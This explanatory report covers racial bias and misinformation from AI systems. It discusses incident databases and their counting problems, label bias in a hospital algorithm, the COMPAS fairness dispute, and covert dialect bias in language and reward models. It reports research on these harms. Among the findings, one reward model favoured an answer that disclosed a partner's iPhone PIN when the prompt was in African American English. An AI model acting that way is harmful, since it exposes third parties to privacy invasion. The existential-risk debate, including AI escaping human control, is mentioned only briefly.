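# Racial bias and misinformation from AI systems: how they arise and whether they are accelerating

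## What would show that these harms are accelerating?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can treat people differently by race, and they can produce, repeat and spread false information. Racial bias here means that a system systematically treats racial groups differently, or makes errors about them at different rates, without relevant differences between the people to justify it. Misinformation means false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive.

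The AI Incident Database, a public archive that editors build from press reports and submissions, contains examples of both harms. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) includes an AI telephone system at Washington state's Department of Licensing that reportedly failed to give Spanish-language service to callers who asked for it. In the United States, such a failure affects Hispanic callers far more often than others, although language is not the same as race. Atherton's August *AI Incident Roundup* includes a misinformation case from Daejeon, South Korea, where a wolf escaped in April 2026 and a picture that someone had apparently made with AI reportedly misled the authorities searching for it.

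A single false picture is enough to show misinformation, but showing bias usually takes more evidence. When police arrest the wrong person because of a face recognition match, the case is evidence of an error. Only a comparison of error rates between racial groups can show whether the system makes more errors for some groups than others.

Several kinds of AI can contribute to these harms. Scoring systems rank people for jobs, loans or medical care, and a biased score can keep someone from getting any of these. Face recognition compares a photograph with stored ones. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text from patterns in their training data, and those patterns include prejudices and false claims. Image and video generators can depict events that never happened. Recommendation algorithms choose which posts and videos people see, which affects how far false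 claims spread.

### The dispute over present and future harms

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, considers the harms urgent. He told Booth (2026), for the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that press reports capture only "a fraction of the lived realities" of the people affected. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told Booth that misinformation and the erosion of rights look minor one incident at a time but add up to significant harm. Others are more skeptical, at least about elections. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, noted that misinformation affected the 2024 elections less than many people had expected. A large amount of AI-made misinformation may therefore have little effect.

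The claim that these harms are growing often comes up in the debate over whether attention to future AI risks crowds out attention to present ones. The future risks are existential, in that AI systems might escape human control, with consequences as bad as human extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking such risks seriously, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords took a milder view. It called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, including disinformation, but it did not rule out catastrophe.

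*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the assumptions behind the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. In one version of the complaint, such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then draw effort away from those harms. But the release of ChatGPT could explain the investment, and the investment could explain the talk. More money for AI also doesn't necessarily mean less care about its present harms. The complaint is stronger where technology executives resist regulation and recommend self-regulation instead, which the paper accepts could distract from current harms.

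Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about existential risks. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and how much each would matter.

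The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference just missed statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). The third study, with 4,800 participants, tested for the same drop and did not find it. In every group of that study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

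This is fairly good evidence against a simple psychological version of the distraction claim, but weaker evidence about institutions. Reading five headlines is a brief exposure, and people filling in rating scales can rate every concern highly, while a funding agency or a newspaper has to choose which concerns to fund or cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The two concerns may also be linked. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can increase existential risks.

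Whoever is right about priorities, the present harms could be speeding up, holding steady or shrinking. That question needs its own evidence.

### Total harm and its parts

The total harm that a system does is the product of three quantities:

total harm = number of uses × rate of harm per use × severity

Much confusion comes from treating the rate of harm, the number of people judged or the severity of each harm as if it alone measured total harm. If a screening tool harms 2% of the 1 million people it judges, it harms 20,000 people. If its replacement harms only 1%, but organisations use it on 5 million people because it is better and cheaper, it harms 50,000. Assuming each harm is equally severe, total harm has increased even though the rate has halved.

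| Process | People judged | Share wronged | People wronged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 1 million | 2% | 20,000 |
| Better tool | 5 million | 1% | 50,000 |
| Human process, same people | 5 million | 3% | 150,000 |

The rate of harm has halved, but the total has risen two and a half times. The total grows whenever use grows by a larger factor than the rate falls, so a developer's report of improvement and a critic's report of more victims can both be true.

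The last row changes the conclusion again. If human staff would otherwise have judged those 5 million people and wronged 3% of them, switching to the better tool prevents 100,000 harms. If nobody would have screened the additional 4 million, then 40,000 of the tool's 50,000 harms are new rather than replacements for human errors. The comparison that applies depends on the facts of each case. A bank that replaces its loan officers, for example, differs from a chatbot that answers questions people would never have asked anyone.

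Racial bias is harder to track because the harm lies in a difference between groups. Suppose a system makes errors on 4% of Black applicants and 2% of white applicants, and its successor makes errors on 2% and 1%. The gap has shrunk from two percentage points to one, but a Black applicant is still twice as likely as a white applicant to be affected by an error. Bias has fallen if it is measured as the difference between the two rates, but not if it is measured as their ratio. A study that reports only the overall error rate provides neither measure.

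Severity is the hardest of the three to quantify. There is no obvious common unit for a false picture that sends a search party the wrong way and a false accusation that puts someone in jail. Tracking each kind of harm separately is usually safer than adding them together.

### Growth and acceleration

A harm is accelerating when each increase is larger than the one before. Yearly totals of 10, 20 and 30 show steady growth of 10 a year, while totals of 10, 20 and 40 show acceleration, because the yearly increase goes from 10 to 20. Any claim of acceleration needs at least three measurements, taken at equal intervals, because two give only one increase and nothing to compare it with. If the three totals are *a*, *b* and *c*, growth is accelerating when *c* − 2*b* + *a* is above zero. The result is 0 for the first series and 10 for the second.

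Harms can accelerate, meaning that each increase is larger than the last, even while their percentage growth slows. If yearly totals go from 10 to 20 to 35, the increase grows from 10 to 15, but percentage growth falls from 100% to 75%. The measurements must cover the same kind of event, counted in the same way, over the same territory. At least three are needed, and preferably more, because one unusual year can produce or hide an acceleration.

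### What the available counts measure

Figures on AI adoption give only a rough idea of how fast the first factor in the formula, the number of uses, has grown. Generative AI, which produces text, images or video, reached 53% of the population within three years, and 88% of surveyed firms had adopted AI, according to the company HaystackID's summary of the 2026 AI Index. These figures count adopters rather than uses, so a person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as one who asks fifty a day.

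The most quoted numbers on harm are counts of incidents. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The security blog RockCyber notes that the 2024 figure was 56.4% higher than the 2023 figure, which puts 2023 at about 149. These three counts pass the test for acceleration, because the yearly rise grew from 84 to 129. The percentage growth hardly changed, going from about 56% to 55%.

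The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger count, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its software scans world news and sorts events into incidents, where AI has led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Stanford HAI reports that incidents alone peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. By early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards together, about 725 more than it showed around 10 November. Because that total includes hazards, it counts events that have hurt nobody. Entries from early December include a warning from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and Tesla's plan for worldwide autonomous driving by 2027.

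Reported incidents appear to be accelerating, but reports can increase even if harm does not. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise AI as the cause, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's scope. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, one harm in 64 would enter the database. If journalists then grew more interested in AI and one filter began to let through three-quarters, the count would rise by 50% with no change in actual harm, which is close to the AI Incident Database's growth in a year.

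Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The editors' choices also affect the count. A cluster of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concerns Kosovo because Atherton chose to search the local press there and work backwards. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The OECD has a different comparability problem, because it switched from older software to language models for sorting events in November 2024. It has been relabelling earlier events to match, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

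Counting entries is also a poor way to measure harm. When NewsGuard published an audit of false claims by leading chatbots in 2025, the OECD logged the whole study as one incident, *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year*, giving it the same weight as a single faked photograph would get. The OECD's software classed most of the newspaper articles about the audit as describing an incident, but at least one as describing only a hazard.

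Changes in media attention can lower the number of reported incidents as well as raise it. As AI becomes routine, each failure is less newsworthy, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that this growing underreporting heavily outweighs the extra reports that publicity brings. Harms that build slowly rarely make the news, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) points out in a study of incidents involving children. Racial bias is especially easy to miss because rejected applicants seldom learn that they were rejected because of a score, let alone how the same system scored others. Databases that rely on media coverage also overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

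The overall count combines categories with different trends. Booth found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use rose eightfold from 2022. Malicious use includes deliberate disinformation, so whether false information appears to be rising or falling depends partly on how incidents are classified. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that unfair discrimination has made up a shrinking share of incidents in its "Discrimination and Toxicity" category since 2020, while the share involving exposure to toxic content has grown. The number of discrimination incidents could still have risen over that period.

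The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share is a poor measure of harm. AI news also includes stock prices and product launches, and more coverage of those could lower the share even if AI harmed more people. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a better method, adapted from disease tracking. It divides incidents by a measure of exposure suited to each type of system, corrects for reporting delays, and uses Google search trends to separate changes in risk from surges of public interest.

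Surveys of organisations do not depend on press coverage. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Two years of data are not yet enough to show acceleration. There is even less data on the rate of racial bias, and Stanford HAI finds that no standardised data exist to track fairness over time. The evidence therefore has to come from studies of particular systems, and few researchers have run the same test three times, the minimum needed to show acceleration.

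## How do AI systems come to treat racial groups differently?

AI systems usually come to treat racial groups differently because of the text or records they learn from, the outcome that developers have them predict, or the opinions of the people who rate their answers. Developers rarely intend this, and some remove race from the data before they start. Greater capability helps with some of these causes more than others. A better model may learn more from scarce data, but if its developers chose the wrong outcome to predict, it will only predict that outcome more accurately.

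### Stereotypes in training text

A language model learns by predicting the next word across a large body of text. If the name of a racial group often appears near words about crime or poverty, learning that link improves the model's predictions. The basic training procedure does not distinguish between links that reflect a fact, a piece of history or a slur.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found such links inside three open models of similar size: Llama-3.1-8B (United States), Mistral-7B (France) and Qwen2.5-7B (China). They searched for neurons, the single units of a network, that push a model's output towards words connected with a racial group, then listed the words each neuron promoted most. Many neurons promoted plain group names or countries. But all three models had neurons that tied Native Americans to words such as "colonial", and one Qwen neuron for Black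 patients promoted "racist", "segregation" and "Harlem". Offensive terms for Black people also appeared across the models, despite their different origins.

Some of these links are harmless in themselves. Segregation is part of Black American history, and a model without that link would lack accurate historical information. Hu and colleagues argue that the bias arises when a model applies such information where race is irrelevant.

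### Thin data on African American English

Systems also tend to make more errors on people their training data barely cover. *Toward equitable digital health* gives the example of a medical algorithm that learns from big-city hospitals and may perform poorly on rural patients. One well-studied gap in language models concerns African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Its grammar allows "He at home" without "is", and uses "be" for habits, as in "He be driving".

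AAE makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026). The figures come from *Data Caricatures* (2025), for which Deas, Vente and colleagues ran a dialect classifier over 12 open collections. The share is lowest in RedPajama, with about 63,000 AAE documents out of 968 million, and highest in RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering. The range excludes FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages used as a baseline, where the share was 0.0009%.

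These percentages are rough. The classifier learned from Twitter posts, and it was less reliable on C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Three AAE speakers read a sample of the C4 texts it had flagged and found features of AAE in fewer than half. It did worst on texts it rated at least 90% likely to be AAE, of which the readers confirmed 23%. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The true share could therefore be lower, although the classifier can also miss AAE inside documents that are mostly in standard American English. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) cites an earlier estimate for C4 of 0.07%, which matches the newer one, but both relied on the same classifier.

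Part of the shortage arises when developers filter web text to remove obscene or low-quality pages. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to discard AAE than standard American English. C4's makers also used a list of forbidden words, which removed about 37% of the AAE documents but only 8% of all documents, going by the counts in *Data Caricatures*.

The list did remove some offensive material, and dropping it would let that material back in. Even after filtering, the readers judged that about a quarter of the AAE texts reinforced stereotypes, although they agreed on this no more often than chance would predict. They agreed much better on who had written the texts, and judged 51% of them unlikely to be by native speakers. Some texts came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. C4 therefore gives a model little AAE to learn from, and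 some of that AAE is caricature.

### Human feedback that rewards one way of speaking

After the first stage of training, developers usually adjust a chatbot to give answers that people like. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second system, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would choose. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Any preference the reward model picks up, including one for a particular dialect, can pass into the chatbot.

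In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English (AAE), and counted a reward model as correct when it scored the better answer higher. All 17 were less accurate on the AAE versions, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One reward model favoured a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but favoured the answer that gave the PIN away when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

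It is less clear whether reward models penalise AAE itself. All 17 models scored standard English higher in the test that used the software's translations. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. AAE speakers rated the naturalness of part of the translation method at only about 3 out of 5, so some of the lower scores in the first test may reflect odd-looking text rather than AAE. The second test is also limited, because its texts were mostly tweets, which the models had to score without any prompt. Rewriting the prompts with equally odd but race-neutral misspellings would help to show whether the models penalise AAE or odd-looking text.

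The models also gave higher scores to standard English answers when the user had written in AAE. This isn't necessarily harmful, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. But a model can understand AAE without imitating it, and the loss of accuracy is a problem for users whichever kind of reply they prefer.

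### Predicting cost in place of need

Developers of scoring systems have to turn a vague goal, such as finding the patients who need the most help, into an outcome that a computer can predict from records. A poor choice of outcome can produce racial bias even when the data are plentiful and the predictions accurate. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this "label bias", because "label" is the technical term for the outcome that a system learns to predict.

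*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented a large case of racial bias in health care. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They use commercial algorithms to choose the patients, and the industry estimates that these tools score about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained one algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital, along with their medical records and costs. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

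Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost in the next year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But cost was a poor proxy, or measurable stand-in, for need. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point instead to barriers such as transport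 and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

To estimate how many places this cost Black patients, the researchers simulated a corrected ranking. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That is the result of an idealised exercise, and real algorithms with better targets moved the share less. The researchers trained three of their own, all without race:

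| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the target made the algorithm less accurate at identifying high-cost patients. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the first algorithm and 12.1% under the third. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, no longer targeting cost alone reduced the bias by 84%.

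Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the racial bias in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that followed the scores and ignored race. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores, the share would have been 26.9%.

A more powerful algorithm would not have solved this problem, because predicting cost more accurately would have reproduced the gap in spending more closely. The error was also common in the industry. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. Individual doctors' mistakes vary, but one questionable choice in these algorithms could affect patients at many hospitals in the same direction.

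### Proxies that reveal race

Removing race from the inputs did not help in the hospital case because the target was biased. It can also fail because other inputs correlate with race. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for loans in a town with a northern and a southern postcode, and 80% of the Black applicants live in the north while 80% of the white applicants live in the south. A lender that turns down everyone in the north rejects 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones without recording anyone's race.

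In a 2020 comment for *Nature*, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe how a parole algorithm might leave out ethnicity but keep the number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in past policing. They write that most data carry some such bias, so developers can end up choosing between biased data and no data. Proxies can also be hard to spot. The *Checklist* describes a stroke model in which screening for colon cancer helped to predict strokes. The screening has nothing to do with strokes, but it identifies people who see doctors often, and access to doctors differs by race.

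Dialect can act as a proxy for race, so models can judge speakers of African American English (AAE) more harshly even if nobody mentions race. Haq and Saldías found that two open models refused requests more often when users introduced themselves as Black, but almost never refused when the instructions were in AAE. This suggests that safety training makes models react more to the word "Black" than to other signs of race. The evidence is narrow because the AAE condition relied on an artificial instruction beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this".

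Hu and colleagues looked for the same distinction inside their three models, using sentences from hospital notes. Some sentences stated a patient's race, while others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. For each kind, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify race from the model's internal activity, then looked for the neurons that contributed most to that signal. These were mainly neurons for group names when race was stated and for places when it was hinted at. The places were Haiti and Nigeria for Black patients and Russia for white patients, as Russian was the most common language among the white patients in the notes. The two sets of neurons overlapped only partly, so locating where a model represents the word "Black" does not reveal everything in it that signals race.

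The researchers then asked each model to guess patients' race from the hints alone. Llama labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times, while Mistral's most common error was labelling white patients as Black (16 times). To test whether the neurons they had found caused these errors, the researchers reversed the neurons' activity and made it five times as strong. Reversing the neurons for stated race corrected all of Qwen's errors of this kind, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's. Reversing the neurons for hints worked less well and left some of the bias in place. When the researchers made the reversed activity twenty times as strong, 63% of Qwen's answers were no longer valid.

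This shows that the neurons influence the answer, but suppressing them is far from a fix. If a neuron promotes the word "Asian", suppressing it makes that answer less likely for everyone, including patients who are Asian. Two of the three models also had very few errors to correct. Hu and colleagues did not test treatment recommendations, which are a different task from guessing a patient's race.

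### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with good data, people can disagree about whether a system is biased, because it can pass one reasonable measure of fairness and fail another. Demographic parity requires a system to select equal shares of each group. By that standard the hospital algorithm favoured Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those it selected automatically. Calibration requires a given score to mean the same thing for each group. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness.

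The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its questionnaire does not ask about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of the white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white ones reoffended.

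Both sets of figures are correct, and a simplified example shows how. Suppose "high risk" means a 60% chance of reoffending and "low risk" means a 20% chance, in both groups. Group A has 75 high-risk and 25 low-risk people, and group B has 25 high-risk and 75 low-risk people.

| Group | Rating | People | Reoffend | Do not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High risk | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| A | Low risk | 25 | 5 | 20 |
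| B | High risk | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| B | Low risk | 75 | 15 | 60 |

The ratings are perfectly calibrated, but of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend, 30 (60%) are rated high-risk. In group B, only 10 of the 70 who would not reoffend (14%) are rated high-risk. The opposite error is more common in group B, where half of those who reoffend were rated low-risk, compared with 10% in group A.

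The cause is the difference in overall reoffending, which is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published in 2017:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, *v* is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and *t* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates as high risk. For group A, the formula gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60%. If two groups differ in *p*, a tool with the same *v* for both cannot also have equal rates of both kinds of error unless its predictions are perfect. Better prediction reduces the conflict because the middle term shrinks towards zero as *v* approaches 100%.

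Northpointe's argument is strongest on what a judge can infer from a rating. To bring group A's false positive rate down to about 14%, the tool could keep the high-risk rating for only 18 of the 75 people in that group who have it. People rated low risk would then have a 48% chance of reoffending in group A and a 20% chance in group B, so a judge would need to know a defendant's race to interpret the rating. Two people with the same 60% risk could also get different ratings because of their group.

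ProPublica's strongest argument is about who the mistakes harm. People who would never reoffend get no benefit from a rating that is accurate on average, and in group A they are four times as likely as in group B to get a rating that could keep them in jail. Calibration does not limit that harm, so a court that cares most about wrongful detention has good reason to look at error rates first.

Arithmetic alone can't settle the choice between them, but it does show how much depends on *p*. In the Broward County data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants "reoffended", meaning that police arrested them again. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of that gap comes from policing, and a tool that is well calibrated for arrests is biased as a measure of crime, much as the hospital algorithm was well calibrated for cost but biased as a measure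 of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues could check costs against medical records, but nobody has a comparable record of crimes that never led to an arrest.

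## How racially biased are language models, and do larger ones do better?

Language models can describe Black people warmly and still judge someone harshly for writing in African American English (AAE). Bias is overt when it appears in response to a prompt that names a race, and covert when the prompt contains only an indirect sign of race, such as a dialect or a first name. Making models larger has reduced overt bias in some tests, but there is little evidence that it reduces covert bias, and several studies suggest it has the opposite effect.

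### The matched-guise test

Much of the evidence on covert bias comes from the matched-guise test, which language researchers have used on people since 1960. Listeners hear the same message in two languages or dialects and judge the speaker's character. If they find the speaker less intelligent in one recording, they are reacting to the way of speaking.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the test for language models:

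1. They took tweets in AAE and translations of them into standard English. One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".
2. They put each version into the same unfinished sentence: *A person who says "…" tends to be*
3. They recorded how likely the model was to continue with each of 37 adjectives, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".
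4. For each adjective, they divided the probability after the AAE tweet by the probability after the standard English one, and took the logarithm.
5. They averaged the results over 2,019 pairs of tweets and repeated the test with eight other wordings of the unfinished sentence.

As a formula, with *n* pairs of tweets:

association of adjective *x* with AAE = (1/*n*) × Σ log [ *p*(*x* | AAE tweet) / *p*(*x* | standard English tweet) ]

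Suppose a model gives "lazy" a 2% chance after an AAE tweet and a 1% chance after its translation. The ratio is 2, and the score is its logarithm, about 0.69. A score above zero means the model links the word to AAE, and zero means the dialect makes no difference.

The translations are not perfect. One turns "finna", which means "about to", into "finally", and another replaces a racial slur with "guy", which could change a model's judgement by itself. The researchers therefore also tested single features of the dialect, such as the habitual "be" and "ain't", and each one triggered negative stereotypes. They report that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard spelling could explain the results.

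### Hofmann's results for older models

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, all now old: several sizes of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 linked African American English (AAE) most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead, the model's top five words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

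The adjectives came from surveys in which Americans chose the words that best described various ethnic groups. The models' covert associations were closest to the answers from 1933, but more negative than those from 1933 or any later survey. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the people surveyed knew that the question was about race and could hide what they thought, whereas the models were reacting to dialect alone. A fair comparison would give people the same pairs of tweets.

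The researchers also set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant that had nothing to do with any crime. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAE and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in 27.7% of cases with AAE tweets and 22.8% with standard English ones.

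These averages mostly reflect the older models, which came in several sizes. The gap in convictions was wider in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two that had learned from human feedback:

| Model | Convicted (AAE) | Convicted (standard English) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 3.7 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 18.0 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 14.5 |

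The gap in death sentences followed a less regular pattern. It was 10.8 points for GPT-3.5, 4.3 for GPT-4, and practically zero for T5. The models also tended to match AAE with less prestigious jobs, although the link was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5.

To see whether size mattered, Hofmann and colleagues measured how much more strongly each model linked African American English with the stereotypes of 1933 than with other adjectives. They concluded that larger models showed more covert prejudice and less overt prejudice. T5 fits this well. From its smallest version, with 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), to its largest, with 2.8 billion, the covert score rose from 0.005 to 0.113, while the overt score fell from 0.088 to −0.091. But GPT-2's covert score hardly changed, from 0.087 in its smallest version to 0.089 in its largest. The overall trend also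 relies on GPT-3.5, which differs from the other models in much more than size.

The evidence on human feedback comes from comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the words the models used to describe Black people improved from −0.22 to 1.05. The words they linked to African American English did not change significantly, going from −1.15 to −1.03. Feedback therefore didn't clearly worsen covert bias, but it did widen the gap between how the models described Black people and the words they linked to African American English.

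### Names and dialect in newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, more than 4 million yes-or-no questions about short texts. In one experiment, people in the texts introduced themselves with first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arab people. In the other, the same text appeared in standard English and in African American English (AAE). The gap between two versions is the share of yes answers for one minus the share for the other, so a gap of −0.10 means ten fewer yes answers per 100 questions.

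| Question about the text or person | AAE minus standard English | Black names minus white names |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | −0.009 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | −0.020 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | +0.031 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.148 | −0.060 |

The difference between the results for names and dialect is very large, considering that both are indirect signs of race. Only 116 of the 2,964 comparisons between names (3.9%) were statistically significant. Still, some of the small gaps followed stereotypes in nearly every model. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more aggressive, and 17 rated people with Asian names as more intelligent but less suited to leading. This agreement is weaker evidence than 19 independent experiments would be, because the models learn from much of the same web text.

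Names from most minorities made people seem more hireable. The advantage for Arab names was 0.076 on average and significant in 12 models. Black names had an advantage in all 19 models, but it was too small to be significant in any single model. Hispanic names had no advantage. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models against discrimination by name in hiring, because outsiders can easily check for it, and have overcorrected. That would explain why AAE had no such protection, but testing the idea would require comparing the same models before and after the training.

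The design probably exaggerates the contrast. Software picked the names, and some are weak signals of ethnicity, such as Arlene and Alain for Arab people and Chadwick and Derrick for Black people. But the AAE texts use features of the dialect wherever the grammar allows. Törnberg compared them only with standard English, not with equally casual writing in another dialect, so some of the gap in "professional tone" may reflect a judgement about informality that many human readers would share.

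Informality doesn't explain the answers about crime well, though. Llama 4 Maverick, the most extreme of the 19 models, answered yes to a question about prison for 22% of the AAE introductions and none of the standard English ones.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on real tweets rather than invented texts. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six were more likely to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" than "Imma stay in my room", and all six leaned towards standard English across the whole collection. When labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the models gave the African American English and standard English versions of the same tweet different labels in 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. A different label isn't necessarily a worse one, and some of the disagreement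 may come from small changes in meaning, because another AI model wrote the translations.

### Judging people side by side

Most bias tests show a model one person at a time, but employers usually choose between applicants. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested models both ways, presenting tweets individually and side by side, with the 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann had used. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The researchers expressed each gap in ratings as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

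The models gave Standard English better ratings even when they saw one tweet at a time, and the gap widened on most traits when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, *d* was above 0.5 on eight traits in the separate ratings and on 11 in the comparison, and it grew by about 52% on average. Other versions of Llama had smaller gaps in the comparison than Llama 3.1 8B did. The set-up may draw attention to dialect because nothing else distinguishes the two tweets, whereas real applicants differ in many other ways.

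Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the rating it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, this narrowed the gap on about half of the traits, although the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When it rated them side by side, the gap narrowed on four traits and widened on eight. Telling the models to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording.

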